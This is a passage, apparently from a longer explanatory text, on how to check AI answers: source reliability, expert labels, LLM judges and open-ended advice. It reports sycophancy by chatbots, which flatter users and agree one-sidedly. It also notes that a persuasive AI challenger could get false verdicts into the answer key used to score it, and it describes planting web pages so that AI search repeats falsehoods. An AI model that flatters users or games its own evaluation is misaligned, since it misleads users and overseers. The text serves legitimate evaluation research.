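In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Thomas Germain reports that planting a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists took him only 20 minutes and worked on both ChatGPT and Google. Someone who doubted Google's answer and checked it with ChatGPT would have seen the two tools agree, but both relied on Germain's page, so their correlation in the formula is 1.

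Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this subject, so one page could easily dominate it. On a subject with many good pages, a single false one would have more competition. But someone with a commercial or political motive can publish several pages, and language models make it easy to word each one differently, so comparing the text would probably not reveal that they share a source.

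AI search tools often cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The tools cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of these as AI-written. The share ranged from about 7% of ChatGPT's sources to 28% of Copilot's.

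The true figure may be higher. In the researchers' own tests, Pangram labeled none of 200 human texts as AI-written, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, about 23% of those pages would be AI-written. That estimate is rough because the 105 articles came from only seven websites, and the researchers had to assume that AI had written all of them.

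An AI-written page may not be a separate source. It may contain the same error as the answer being checked if a model wrote it from memory, and it adds nothing to the original if a model rewrote an existing article. Readers are unlikely to notice, since Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for AI disclosures on 200 of the pages that Pangram had flagged and found none. They didn't measure how accurate the pages were, and an AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong.

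### Ranking sources by authority

One way to limit the effect of bad pages is to give more weight to sources with a better record. Suppose an official register gives the right founding date for a museum 95% of the time and hobby websites do so 70% of the time. The register and one website disagree, and one of their two dates must be right. The odds in favour of the register are then

(0.95 × 0.30) : (0.05 × 0.70), or about 8 to 1.

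If four websites agree and their errors are independent, together they narrowly outweigh the register, by about 1.6 to 1. If three of them copied the fourth, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the register. A checker therefore needs to account for copying as well as rank its sources. If it counts each copy as a separate source, enough weak pages will eventually outweigh a strong one.

The measured benefits of ranking sources are mixed. Confact had higher balanced accuracy than CoVer on the posts from X. Its use of credibility ratings may have contributed, but the two also differ in other ways. In an experiment with *ConflictScore*, a model assessed the trustworthiness of each document before another model rewrote its answers. This raised the score only slightly, from 85.03 to 85.19.

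A ranking also has to fit the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that always ranks newspapers above individuals would wrongly favor *Pravda*. Ranking by outlet can also be too coarse, since the *Gleaner* published both the reliable front page on Marley's museum and the later feature with conflicting dates.

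People who disagree about a question may also disagree about how to rank the sources. Schuster and colleagues argue that there is "no perfect, context-free source hierarchy". They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can influence institutions and that people an institution has treated badly may know things about it that its official reports leave out. If someone asks whether a drug regulator ignored patients' complaints, a checker that ranks the regulator above the patients has largely decided the answer before examining the evidence.

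Presenting both sides doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Cattan and colleagues want models to describe conflicting opinions neutrally, but only "authoritative perspectives", so someone still has to decide which perspectives qualify. The same decision separates conflicting opinions, which a model should describe, from misinformation it should ignore, such as the claim that the Moon landings were faked. Even experts may disagree about which pages belong in an answer about fasting and diabetes, where small studies conflict with some medical advice. A checker can at least show which sources it gave more weight and why, so that readers who dispute the ranking can see where it affected the verdict.

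## Using experts as the reference

An AI-written report on scheduling construction projects compared three families of methods and called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach for dynamic and stochastic environments". A checker can't settle this by finding the right passage, because the sentence is a judgement about a whole field. A specialist read the recent reviews and labelled the sentence inconclusive, because the reviews describe reinforcement learning as promising but don't show that it beats the alternatives.

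The example comes from *DeepFact* (Huang et al.), which studied how to check deep research reports. When no text states a claim, researchers usually treat an expert's label as the right answer and count a checker that disagrees as wrong. *DeepFact* tested how often the experts are right.

### Specialists checking reports in their own field

The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health, education and control theory, and each had a first-author, peer-reviewed paper in their area. They wrote research questions about their own specialties, and AI systems produced reports on those questions. Each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, then labelled about 40 claims per report as supported, inconclusive or contradicted.

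About a quarter of the claims were tests whose answers the researchers already knew. The students knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they didn't know which ones.

To make false test claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports. In one, they changed the share of bacterial cells in certain soils that carry an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In another, they changed persistence from one of the factors associated with language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. For the true claims, they chose narrow, cited statements that a language model and then a person confirmed against the source.

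The students labelled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly without AI help, despite reporting high confidence. Faulty test claims are unlikely to explain the low score, because the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers after seeing how the researchers had made the claims.

The 39% is the students' error rate across all the claims, not the share of unsupported claims they accepted. The researchers aimed for four unsupported claims to every supported one, and the final set had 120 unsupported and 23 supported. The students got 56 of these 143 wrong. If an answer counted as correct when it correctly classed a claim as supported or unsupported, at most 23 of the errors were supported claims that the students rejected, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 unsupported ones, or 28% to 47%.

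Huang and colleagues score AI checkers this way but don't specify how they scored the students. If the students also had to distinguish "inconclusive" from "contradicted", some of the 56 errors may be confusions between those two labels, and the students may have accepted less than 28% of the false claims.

The unusual mix of claims also makes 60.8% a poor estimate of how many labels would be right in ordinary work. Someone who rejected every test claim would have scored 84%. Apart from the altered sentences, 27% of the claims in the final dataset were unsupported, even though the researchers had picked more of the claims that looked doubtful. With that mix, students who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would get 87% of the labels right. Those are the most favourable rates consistent with the test result, and real errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted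 ones.

The test measures patience as well as expertise. Few soil scientists would know from memory whether a particular survey found one cell in 1,000 or one in 300, so most would have to open the source. In a pilot study, the researchers found that a single difficult claim could take hours to check and that people's attention faded over long sessions.

### Letting an AI dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure they call Audit-then-Score, which treats the experts' labels as a first draft:

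1. Experts label the claims.
2. An AI checker, called the challenger, checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and written reasons.
3. An auditor, who can be a person or another AI, compares the challenger's case with the existing one and accepts the change if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The researchers update the labels, and only then score the challenger against them.

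The same students acted as auditors against three increasingly strong challengers. They weren't told how good the challengers were, only that both the AI's verdicts and their own could be wrong. Their accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% over the three audits, which together took about half as much expert time as the original labelling. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team's account for general readers, suggests that auditing is easier because an expert compares two concrete cases instead of starting from scratch.

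### Better auditing or better evidence

The rise could mean that experts are good auditors, or just that the AI gave them better evidence. Results from the first audit help distinguish between these explanations. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Student's first label | AI's verdict | Test claims | Student right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
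| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

On the 63 claims where only one of them was right, the students chose the right side 51 times (81%). Although the AI was the better checker, the students did more than copy it. They judged 115 of the 143 claims correctly (80%), and would have judged 104 correctly (73%) if they had adopted all the AI's verdicts.

The AI's wrong rationales persuaded the students to abandon a correct label in 4 of the 23 cases where this could have happened (17%), though the number of cases is small. The first challenger used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and a system that writes more persuasively might succeed more often. Doing so would also raise its score, because each false verdict that the auditor accepts becomes part of the answer key used to score it. Huang and colleagues guard against this by tracking accuracy on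 the hidden test claims and planning a new expert review once AI-driven changes exceed 5% of the labels.

The 16 claims that both the expert and the AI got wrong are a bigger problem, because only disagreements go to the auditor. A shared mistake stays in the labels until a different challenger disputes it. These 16 made up more than half of the 28 errors left after the first audit.

The later gains are harder to interpret. The second challenger was the team's own checker running on GPT-4.1, and the third was the same checker on GPT-5. The students were also seeing the same claims for the third and fourth time, and no comparison group rechecked its labels without AI. When the team used AI models as auditors, weaker and stronger models did about equally well. The team concluded that an audit depends more on the available evidence than on the auditor's skill. If that also holds for people,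 most of the rise after the first audit probably came from better AI evidence.

### A checker scored on labels it helped to write

The team's checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the whole report as context, searches for relevant papers, and runs follow-up queries for details missing from its summaries of those papers. When both used GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval matched 83.4% of the final labels and SAFE, the older search-based checker, matched 55.9%. A program that accepted every claim would have matched about 60%.

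Nearly all of the gain came from accepting more supported claims. DeepFact-Eval accepted 88% of them and SAFE only 41%. Judging from the paper's figures, both rejected roughly four in five of the unsupported claims. SAFE judges claims from short search extracts, which seldom contain everything needed to confirm a sentence based on several papers.

The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because it was the challenger in two of the audits and the students could adopt its verdicts as labels, an advantage SAFE did not have. The hidden test claims avoid this problem because the researchers fixed their answers in advance, and no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on those either. Its lead is therefore probably real but may be smaller than 27.5 points.

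Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on 200 claims from ExpertQA, a dataset on which other checkers do poorly. Its verdicts differed from the original experts' labels on 90 claims. When other experts relabelled 30 of these without seeing either verdict, their labels matched DeepFact-Eval's on 28. The new experts could use AI tools, so they may have shared some of the checker's mistakes, but the original experts were wrong to accept the claim that an in-memory database doesn't save data to disk, because many do.

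### Disagreement among physicians

Most expert judgements can't be tested against known answers, so researchers measure how often experts agree with one another. Agreement is an imperfect substitute, since two experts can make the same mistake. In the *DeepFact* pilot, a second expert from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

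Disagreement is ambiguous too, because it can come from mistakes or from real differences in judgement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI health answers, physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Suppose every case had one right verdict and each physician independently reached it with probability *p*. Two physicians would then agree with probability

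*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 77.5% would make *p* about 0.87, so each physician would be wrong about one time in eight. But agreement could also be 77.5% if no physician made a mistake and every disagreement reflected a defensible difference in judgement.

Missing information explains some of the disagreement among physicians. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the question was clear but the medicine was unsettled, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, so medical uncertainty made almost no difference.

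Suppose somebody asks whether to take ibuprofen for back pain but doesn't mention their medical history. One physician may accept an answer that suits a healthy adult, while another rejects it because the AI didn't ask about kidney disease. A label of "met" or "not met" doesn't record what the physician assumed about the patient. A more complete question might remove the disagreement, but the kinds of uncertainty that Borgohain and Mariathas examined explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

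Differences in how strict physicians are also explain little, only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Much of the rest could come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but this can't be measured because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, a type of abnormal cell growth, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A pathologist who gives two different diagnoses for the same biopsy must be wrong at least once, so this kind of disagreement does indicate error.

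Percentages of agreement can also flatter experts when one verdict is much more common than the other. The HealthBench physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who did that at random would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For HealthBench, it is roughly (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.36.

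Physicians agreed more in some later studies. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, kappa was 0.51. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct, with an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed far less about how difficult the questions were.

Agreement between experts can also vary with the type of judgement within a single study. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the average kappa between each physician and a reference based on the others was 0.81, but individual values were only 0.48 to 0.69 on criteria about applying evidence. Expert labels are probably less reliable for recommendations than for the facts behind them.

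Researchers often settle a disagreement between experts by asking one more. In the German study, an extra rating resolved 92% of the answers that the first ratings had left undecided. This gives those answers a label, but it doesn't show that the outvoted physician was wrong. Adding a rating isn't an option for most HealthBench cases, since 94% of them have exactly two graders and any disagreement is a tie.

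On some tasks, AI graders now agree with physicians about as much as physicians agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that an AI grader scored 0.698 for agreement with the HealthBench physicians, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the physicians scored 0.672 with each other. A grader can score higher than the physicians by staying close to the most common opinion, so it isn't necessarily a better judge of medicine. Results vary by task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians 82% of the time on one set of cases, compared with 77% among the physicians themselves, but on another set GPT-5 gave scores 15 points lower than the physicians did.

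### Disagreement among fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations publish their reasons, which makes it easier to see why their verdicts differ. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had checked only about one statement in ten. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False".

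A preliminary version of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings, but Poynter (2017) pointed out that none had. Lim had reduced two five-point scales to two categories each, so neighbouring ratings could fall into opposite categories. Any study that counts "Half True" as either true or false can create disagreements in the same way.

In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used a program to find 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of them. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

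| Reason for the difference | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 | Snopes has extra labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire". |
| Different focus | 59 | Both found that Congress hadn't raised its own pay by 21%. Snopes chose "False", but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because office budgets had risen. |
| Claims not really the same | 57 | Snopes rated "five people died" in the Capitol riot true, and PolitiFact rated "only one person died" false. |
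| Different dates | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX's vaccination "Unproven". PolitiFact called it "False" three days later. |
| Contradiction | 1 | The two read a remark by the politician Ben Carson differently. |

Few of these differences suggest that either organisation made a mistake. Many would disappear if the label came with the exact claim, the date and the reasons. Scientific labels can go out of date too. Huang and colleagues found a claim, labelled true in one dataset, that ADHD drugs don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The label matched the study it was based on, but later research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

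Fact-checkers may be less reliable than a single contradiction in 749 claims suggests. Most of the claims they publish verdicts on are false, which makes agreement easier, and their verdicts aren't always independent. For example, PolitiFact's article about DMX cited the one by Snopes. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, three professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. All three gave the same rating only 49.3% of the time, and a version of kappa for several raters was 0.38.

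*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found near-complete agreement between PolitiFact and the Washington Post on whether statements by Donald Trump were false, but only a moderate correlation (0.45) between their ratings of how false they were. The near-complete agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Post's database contained only false or misleading statements. If the Post had judged a statement true that PolitiFact called false, the comparison would have counted it as unchecked. A better test is the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, of which only one appeared in the Post's database.

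The Carson case is a real disagreement, and more evidence would not obviously settle it. Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. The claim being checked was that he said this about illegal immigrants caught voting. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it "Mostly False". If a dataset kept only one rating, a checker that used the other reading would be marked wrong. An auditor who had to choose the stronger case would have the same problem, unless the label could record both readings.

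## Open-ended answers that no text can confirm

Whether to leave a job and retrain is an open-ended question, meaning that it has many acceptable answers and no text records the right one. Someone who asks a chatbot this question can look up some of the facts in the reply, but not whether the recommendation is good, and few people have an expert to ask. Developers and researchers use several substitutes for a reference in such cases, and each misses different kinds of errors.

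### How much chatbot use is open-ended

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, 24% for writing and 24% for information. A request counted as information if the answer should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A request for a workout plan that fits the runner's goals and fitness counted as practical guidance.

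Readers can still check some guidance and writing against a text. About 10% of all messages are requests for tutoring or teaching, which count as guidance but often concern textbook facts. In about two-thirds of writing requests, the user supplies a text to edit, translate or summarise, and a reader can compare a summary or translation with the original. Excluding both groups reduces guidance to about 19% of messages and writing to about 8%. On this strict count, roughly 27% of messages are open-ended, compared with 53% if all guidance and writing is included.

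The pattern has held since then. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, quote OpenAI's worldwide figures of 28.8% for guidance, 28.1% for writing and a little under 20% for information. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists the same three as the leading uses in August 2026, though it covers only accounts that individuals manage, not company accounts.

Requests for a personal decision are much rarer. People asked what they themselves should do in about 6% of Claude chats in March and April 2026, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Of those chats, 27% were about health and 26% about careers. Health is also prominent in personal conversations with ChatGPT in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title as the one by Chatterji and colleagues.

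### One piece of advice, sentence by sentence

Suppose Marta, an invented accounts clerk, tells a chatbot that her job bores her and asks whether to leave it and train as a nurse. It replies:

> The nursing course at your local college takes three years and costs €2,000 a year. Your savings would last about eight months without a salary. Hospitals will still be short of nurses when you qualify. Working with patients would end your boredom. A more meaningful job is worth a few years with little money, so resigning is the right choice.

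The five sentences need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Kind | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The course takes three years and costs €2,000 a year | Public fact | The college's website |
| Her savings would last eight months | Fact that only Marta knows | Her bank statements and bills |
| Hospitals will be short of nurses | Prediction | Nothing yet, though forecasts can make it more or less likely |
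| The new job would cure her boredom | Causal guess | Studies of career changers, which give averages |
| A meaningful job is worth the lean years | Value judgement | No reference |

A web search can settle only the first claim. The claim about Marta's savings may look supported when checked against the conversation, because she told the chatbot that she has €12,000 and spends €1,500 a month. But if she forgot some bills and really spends €2,000, the money will last six months instead of eight. Personal advice often depends on an account that nobody else has checked. Anthropic describes conversations in which Claude agreed that another person was in the wrong although it had heard only the user's side.

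A checker may accept the prediction too readily. A government page that projects a shortage of nurses supports the claim that the government expects one, but not that there will be one. The causal guess has a similar problem. A study may find that people who retrained as nurses are less bored than before, but they may differ from Marta, and she can't both retrain and stay to compare the results.

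Suppose the answer is wrong about three things: the college has raised its fee, her savings will last six months, and the shortage will end before she qualifies. A web search can reveal the first error, which is 33% coverage. Checking her bank statements as well would reveal the second and raise coverage to 67%. The third can't be checked for three years, which is too late for her decision.

The value judgement has no right answer on record, but the recommendation that comes with it still depends on facts. If the savings figure is wrong, "hand in your notice" may be bad advice even by Marta's own values. Someone helping her check the answer can ask which facts would change her mind and check those first, without settling how much a meaningful job is worth.

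### Warnings that the answer leaves out

Suppose that in Marta's country, people who resign can't claim unemployment benefit for three months, and that the college also offers the course part-time. The chatbot mentions neither fact. Even if all five of its sentences were beyond dispute, she could resign without knowing that she would have no income or that she could have kept her job.

Both facts are public, but a claim-by-claim checker starts from what the answer contains, and nothing in this answer would lead it to search for the benefit rule. It could check every claim correctly and still score the advice at 100%. If omissions count as errors, they lower coverage, because they aren't in any claim that a reference could address.

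To find an omission, the checker has to start from the question instead, list what a good answer would mention, and look for each item. *Beyond Precision* does something like this for factual questions by collecting facts from relevant documents. Such a list is harder to write for Marta because it depends on her circumstances. The benefit rule matters a great deal if she lives alone on her savings, but very little if her partner can support her. Somebody must also decide what to leave off, since an answer with every possible warning would be too long to use.

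### Asking the same question several times

Without an outside source, a program can at least test whether a model gives the same answer twice. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues, uses this test to find claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model may correctly say that the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C one time, but say KRAS G12D another time.

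The program asks the question several times, and a model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so a change of wording doesn't count as a change of answer. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, *p* is each group's share of the answers, and

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. A high value suggests the model is guessing.

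A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 0 on semantic entropy. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. They then measured how often semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it did so 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% when the model repeated them.

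That failure follows almost directly from the definition, so it matters mainly if such errors are common. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, while repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. Common misconceptions are an obvious source of repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on a test built from misconceptions, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than correct ones only 58% of the time.

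*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines whether an answer is more trustworthy when a model keeps giving it, using runs in which students asked OpenAI models difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time, so agreement barely helped to filter out wrong answers. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% among high-agreement answers. The students hadn't recorded exact model versions, but in a smaller rerun with known versions, GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than the smaller model and no more accurate.

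Newer models usually reason before they answer, which makes errors rarer but makes the remaining ones harder to notice, because wrong answers match more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Taking the most common answer still helped about as much as before, relative to the room for improvement.

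In a long answer, an early error can also make later ones look consistent. If the chatbot invents a grant for Marta's course, it may then give the same application deadline each time, because the deadline follows from the invented grant. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared the first unsupported claim in a run with those directly after it in answers by four small models. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims.

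Answers can also vary without any of them being wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 matched sets of questions. Each set includes a version with one right answer and a version with several, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that names each faction in five of ten samples has an entropy of 0.69, a little below the 0.80 in the earlier example, even though every answer is right. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.59 at separating right from wrong answers on the single-answer questions and 0.43 on those with several.

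Almost all requests for advice have several acceptable answers. Sampling could help with the fee for Marta's course, because answers of €2,000, €3,500 and €900 are clearly unreliable. It can't help much with the recommendation, because ten replies might split between resigning, studying part-time and waiting a year, all of which could be sensible. If all ten recommended resigning, that would show only that the model tends to give this advice.

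### A second model as judge

Another substitute is a judge, a language model that grades another model's answer. Judges do well when given the correct answer as a reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs from a set of factual questions. Its balanced accuracy was 92% with the reference answer, 85% with a text containing the relevant facts and 65% with neither. Part of the reference answer's advantage is that a correct answer repeats it and is therefore easy to recognise.

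Giving a judge a sample answer for an open-ended task can make its judgments worse. In a test on news summaries, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gave the judge a human-written summary. With only that summary, the judge did no better than with nothing, because it marked correct sentences as wrong. With the article itself, its balanced accuracy was 77%. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out. Similarly, a judge that graded Marta's answer against a careers adviser's letter might mark down any sensible idea the adviser hadn't mentioned.

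*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar split among 14 fast models built to give verdicts. On a test where each question has one right answer, a reference raised eleven of them to 90–93% accuracy, about level with Claude Opus. But eleven of the 14 did worse with a reference than with a checklist on a test that includes many requests with no single checkable answer.

A judge without a reference answer must rely on its own knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges are often better at recognising correct answers than at catching wrong ones. In its experiments, the judge answered the question first, then compared its answer with the one it was judging. It became much better at catching errors when its own answer was right. When it was confident in a wrong answer, it used that answer as its reference and penalised correct ones.

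The judge may also make the same mistake as the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, and when they were more accurate. A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are likely to match those of another accurate model.

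*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how strong this effect can be. On its multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose one model answers 100 questions wrongly and a second model also gets 40 of them wrong. The second would give the same wrong answer to about 35 and presumably approve it. It would disagree about the other 65, but that wouldn't show which model was right.

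A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of them, so on 14% of the questions the vote failed to select a right answer that some model had given.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time, Llama-3.1-70B did so too on only 9.6%. The two results are closer than they look, partly because the 9.6% is a share of all those questions, including ones the second model answered correctly, while the 87% counts only models that failed. The legal questions also offered a short list of wrong options, one of which was often especially tempting. A second model can therefore catch many errors on ordinary factual questions, but it is likely to catch fewer where there is a popular wrong answer.

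Tan and colleagues used the limited overlap to build a better detector. They trained a small program on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with a similar program for the first model. For Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions, the combination ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 87% of the time, versus 79% for the first model's program alone. But training required thousands of answers already labelled right or wrong, which nobody has for questions like Marta's.

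Asking a second chatbot for a prediction may add very little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. People's errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would count as about two. If Marta asks three chatbots whether hospitals will still need nurses and all three agree, she has learned little more than the first one told her.

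### Criteria that somebody has to write

A judge can use written criteria, such as "mentions how resigning affects unemployment benefit", instead of a sample answer. Of these substitutes, only criteria directly address omissions, because their author can write them before seeing the answer. Many good answers, even very different ones, can also meet the same criteria.

Checklists can make judging more accurate but still leave many errors. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, one small judge assessing whether answers followed precise instructions was right 28% of the time with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist. People also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, as the physicians did in more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases.

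The criteria contain the judgement that nobody could look up. Suppose one reply to Marta sets out the risks and leaves the decision to her, while another recommends resigning and gives her a detailed plan. The first reply wins if the author gives five points for explaining the risks and three for a clear recommendation, but the second wins if the author swaps the points. Even when a judge applies either list correctly, a reader who sees only the score can't tell that the result came from the author's priorities.

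In its work on personal guidance, Anthropic measured sycophancy, which here means agreeing with or praising users too readily. One of its examples is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Its grader checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships.

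Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. One copy of Claude produced responses, and another graded them against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave. In a test using real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other changes between the two models may have contributed.

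This is good evidence that the behaviour moved towards the criteria, but weaker evidence that the advice improved, because Anthropic wrote the criteria and its models did the grading, with people checking only a small subset. A model could stop flattering Marta and still fail to mention the benefit rule. Anthropic also couldn't observe what people did after a conversation, and it lists what good AI guidance is and how to measure it among the open questions.

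Publishing the criteria would at least let other people object to them. A careers adviser might add the part-time course, and a trade union might give more weight to the loss of income. Having a model write the list is cheaper, but if it omitted the benefit rule from its answer to Marta, it may well leave it out of the criteria too.

### Models that decline to answer

A model can also avoid an error by not answering, but how it should do so depends on what is missing. *Why Don't You Know?* argues that a model should decline or search when it lacks a fact, but ask the user what they mean when the question is ambiguous. If Marta hasn't mentioned her rent, the chatbot needs to ask her about it rather than find a better source about nursing.

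The leading models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

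These rates don't measure how many questions each model can answer correctly. Suppose one model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives 236 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. Another model can correctly answer 400 and guesses on 4% of the rest. It gives 24 wrong answers, or 6% of its total, but leaves 576 questions unanswered. The second model is safer for people who can't check its answers, though the first may be more useful to people who can.

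A low rate of guessing on factual questions also doesn't guarantee a low error rate on other tasks. Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses on AA-Omniscience, but Vectara's checker found problems in 12.1% of its summaries. Nobody can compute a comparable rate for advice, because there is no record of which answers were wrong.

Models sometimes decline to make such judgements. Anthropic describes a user who asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a flattering answer, while Claude Mythos Preview replied that it didn't have enough information. For Marta, a partial refusal would probably be best. The chatbot could give the fee, explain the benefit rule and decline to predict whether nursing would cure her boredom. Refusing altogether could leave some people without help, since some who asked Claude for guidance said they couldn't afford or get access to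 a professional.

### Tests and formal proofs

Some tasks allow a much firmer check even though no text records the right answer. Computer programs are the most common example. Many different programs can do the same job, but anybody can run one and see whether it gives the right results. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that, on school-level mathematics problems with known answers, a simple comparison by a program was more precise than any other method in the study.

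Suppose a model writes a program that calculates how many months someone's savings will last. A test enters €12,000 in savings and €1,500 in monthly spending, and checks that the program returns 8. A correct program passes, but so does one that always returns 8. More tests would expose the second program, though there will always be inputs that nobody has tried. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may misunderstand the task the same way in both. No test of the program can show whether the person really spends €1,500 a month.

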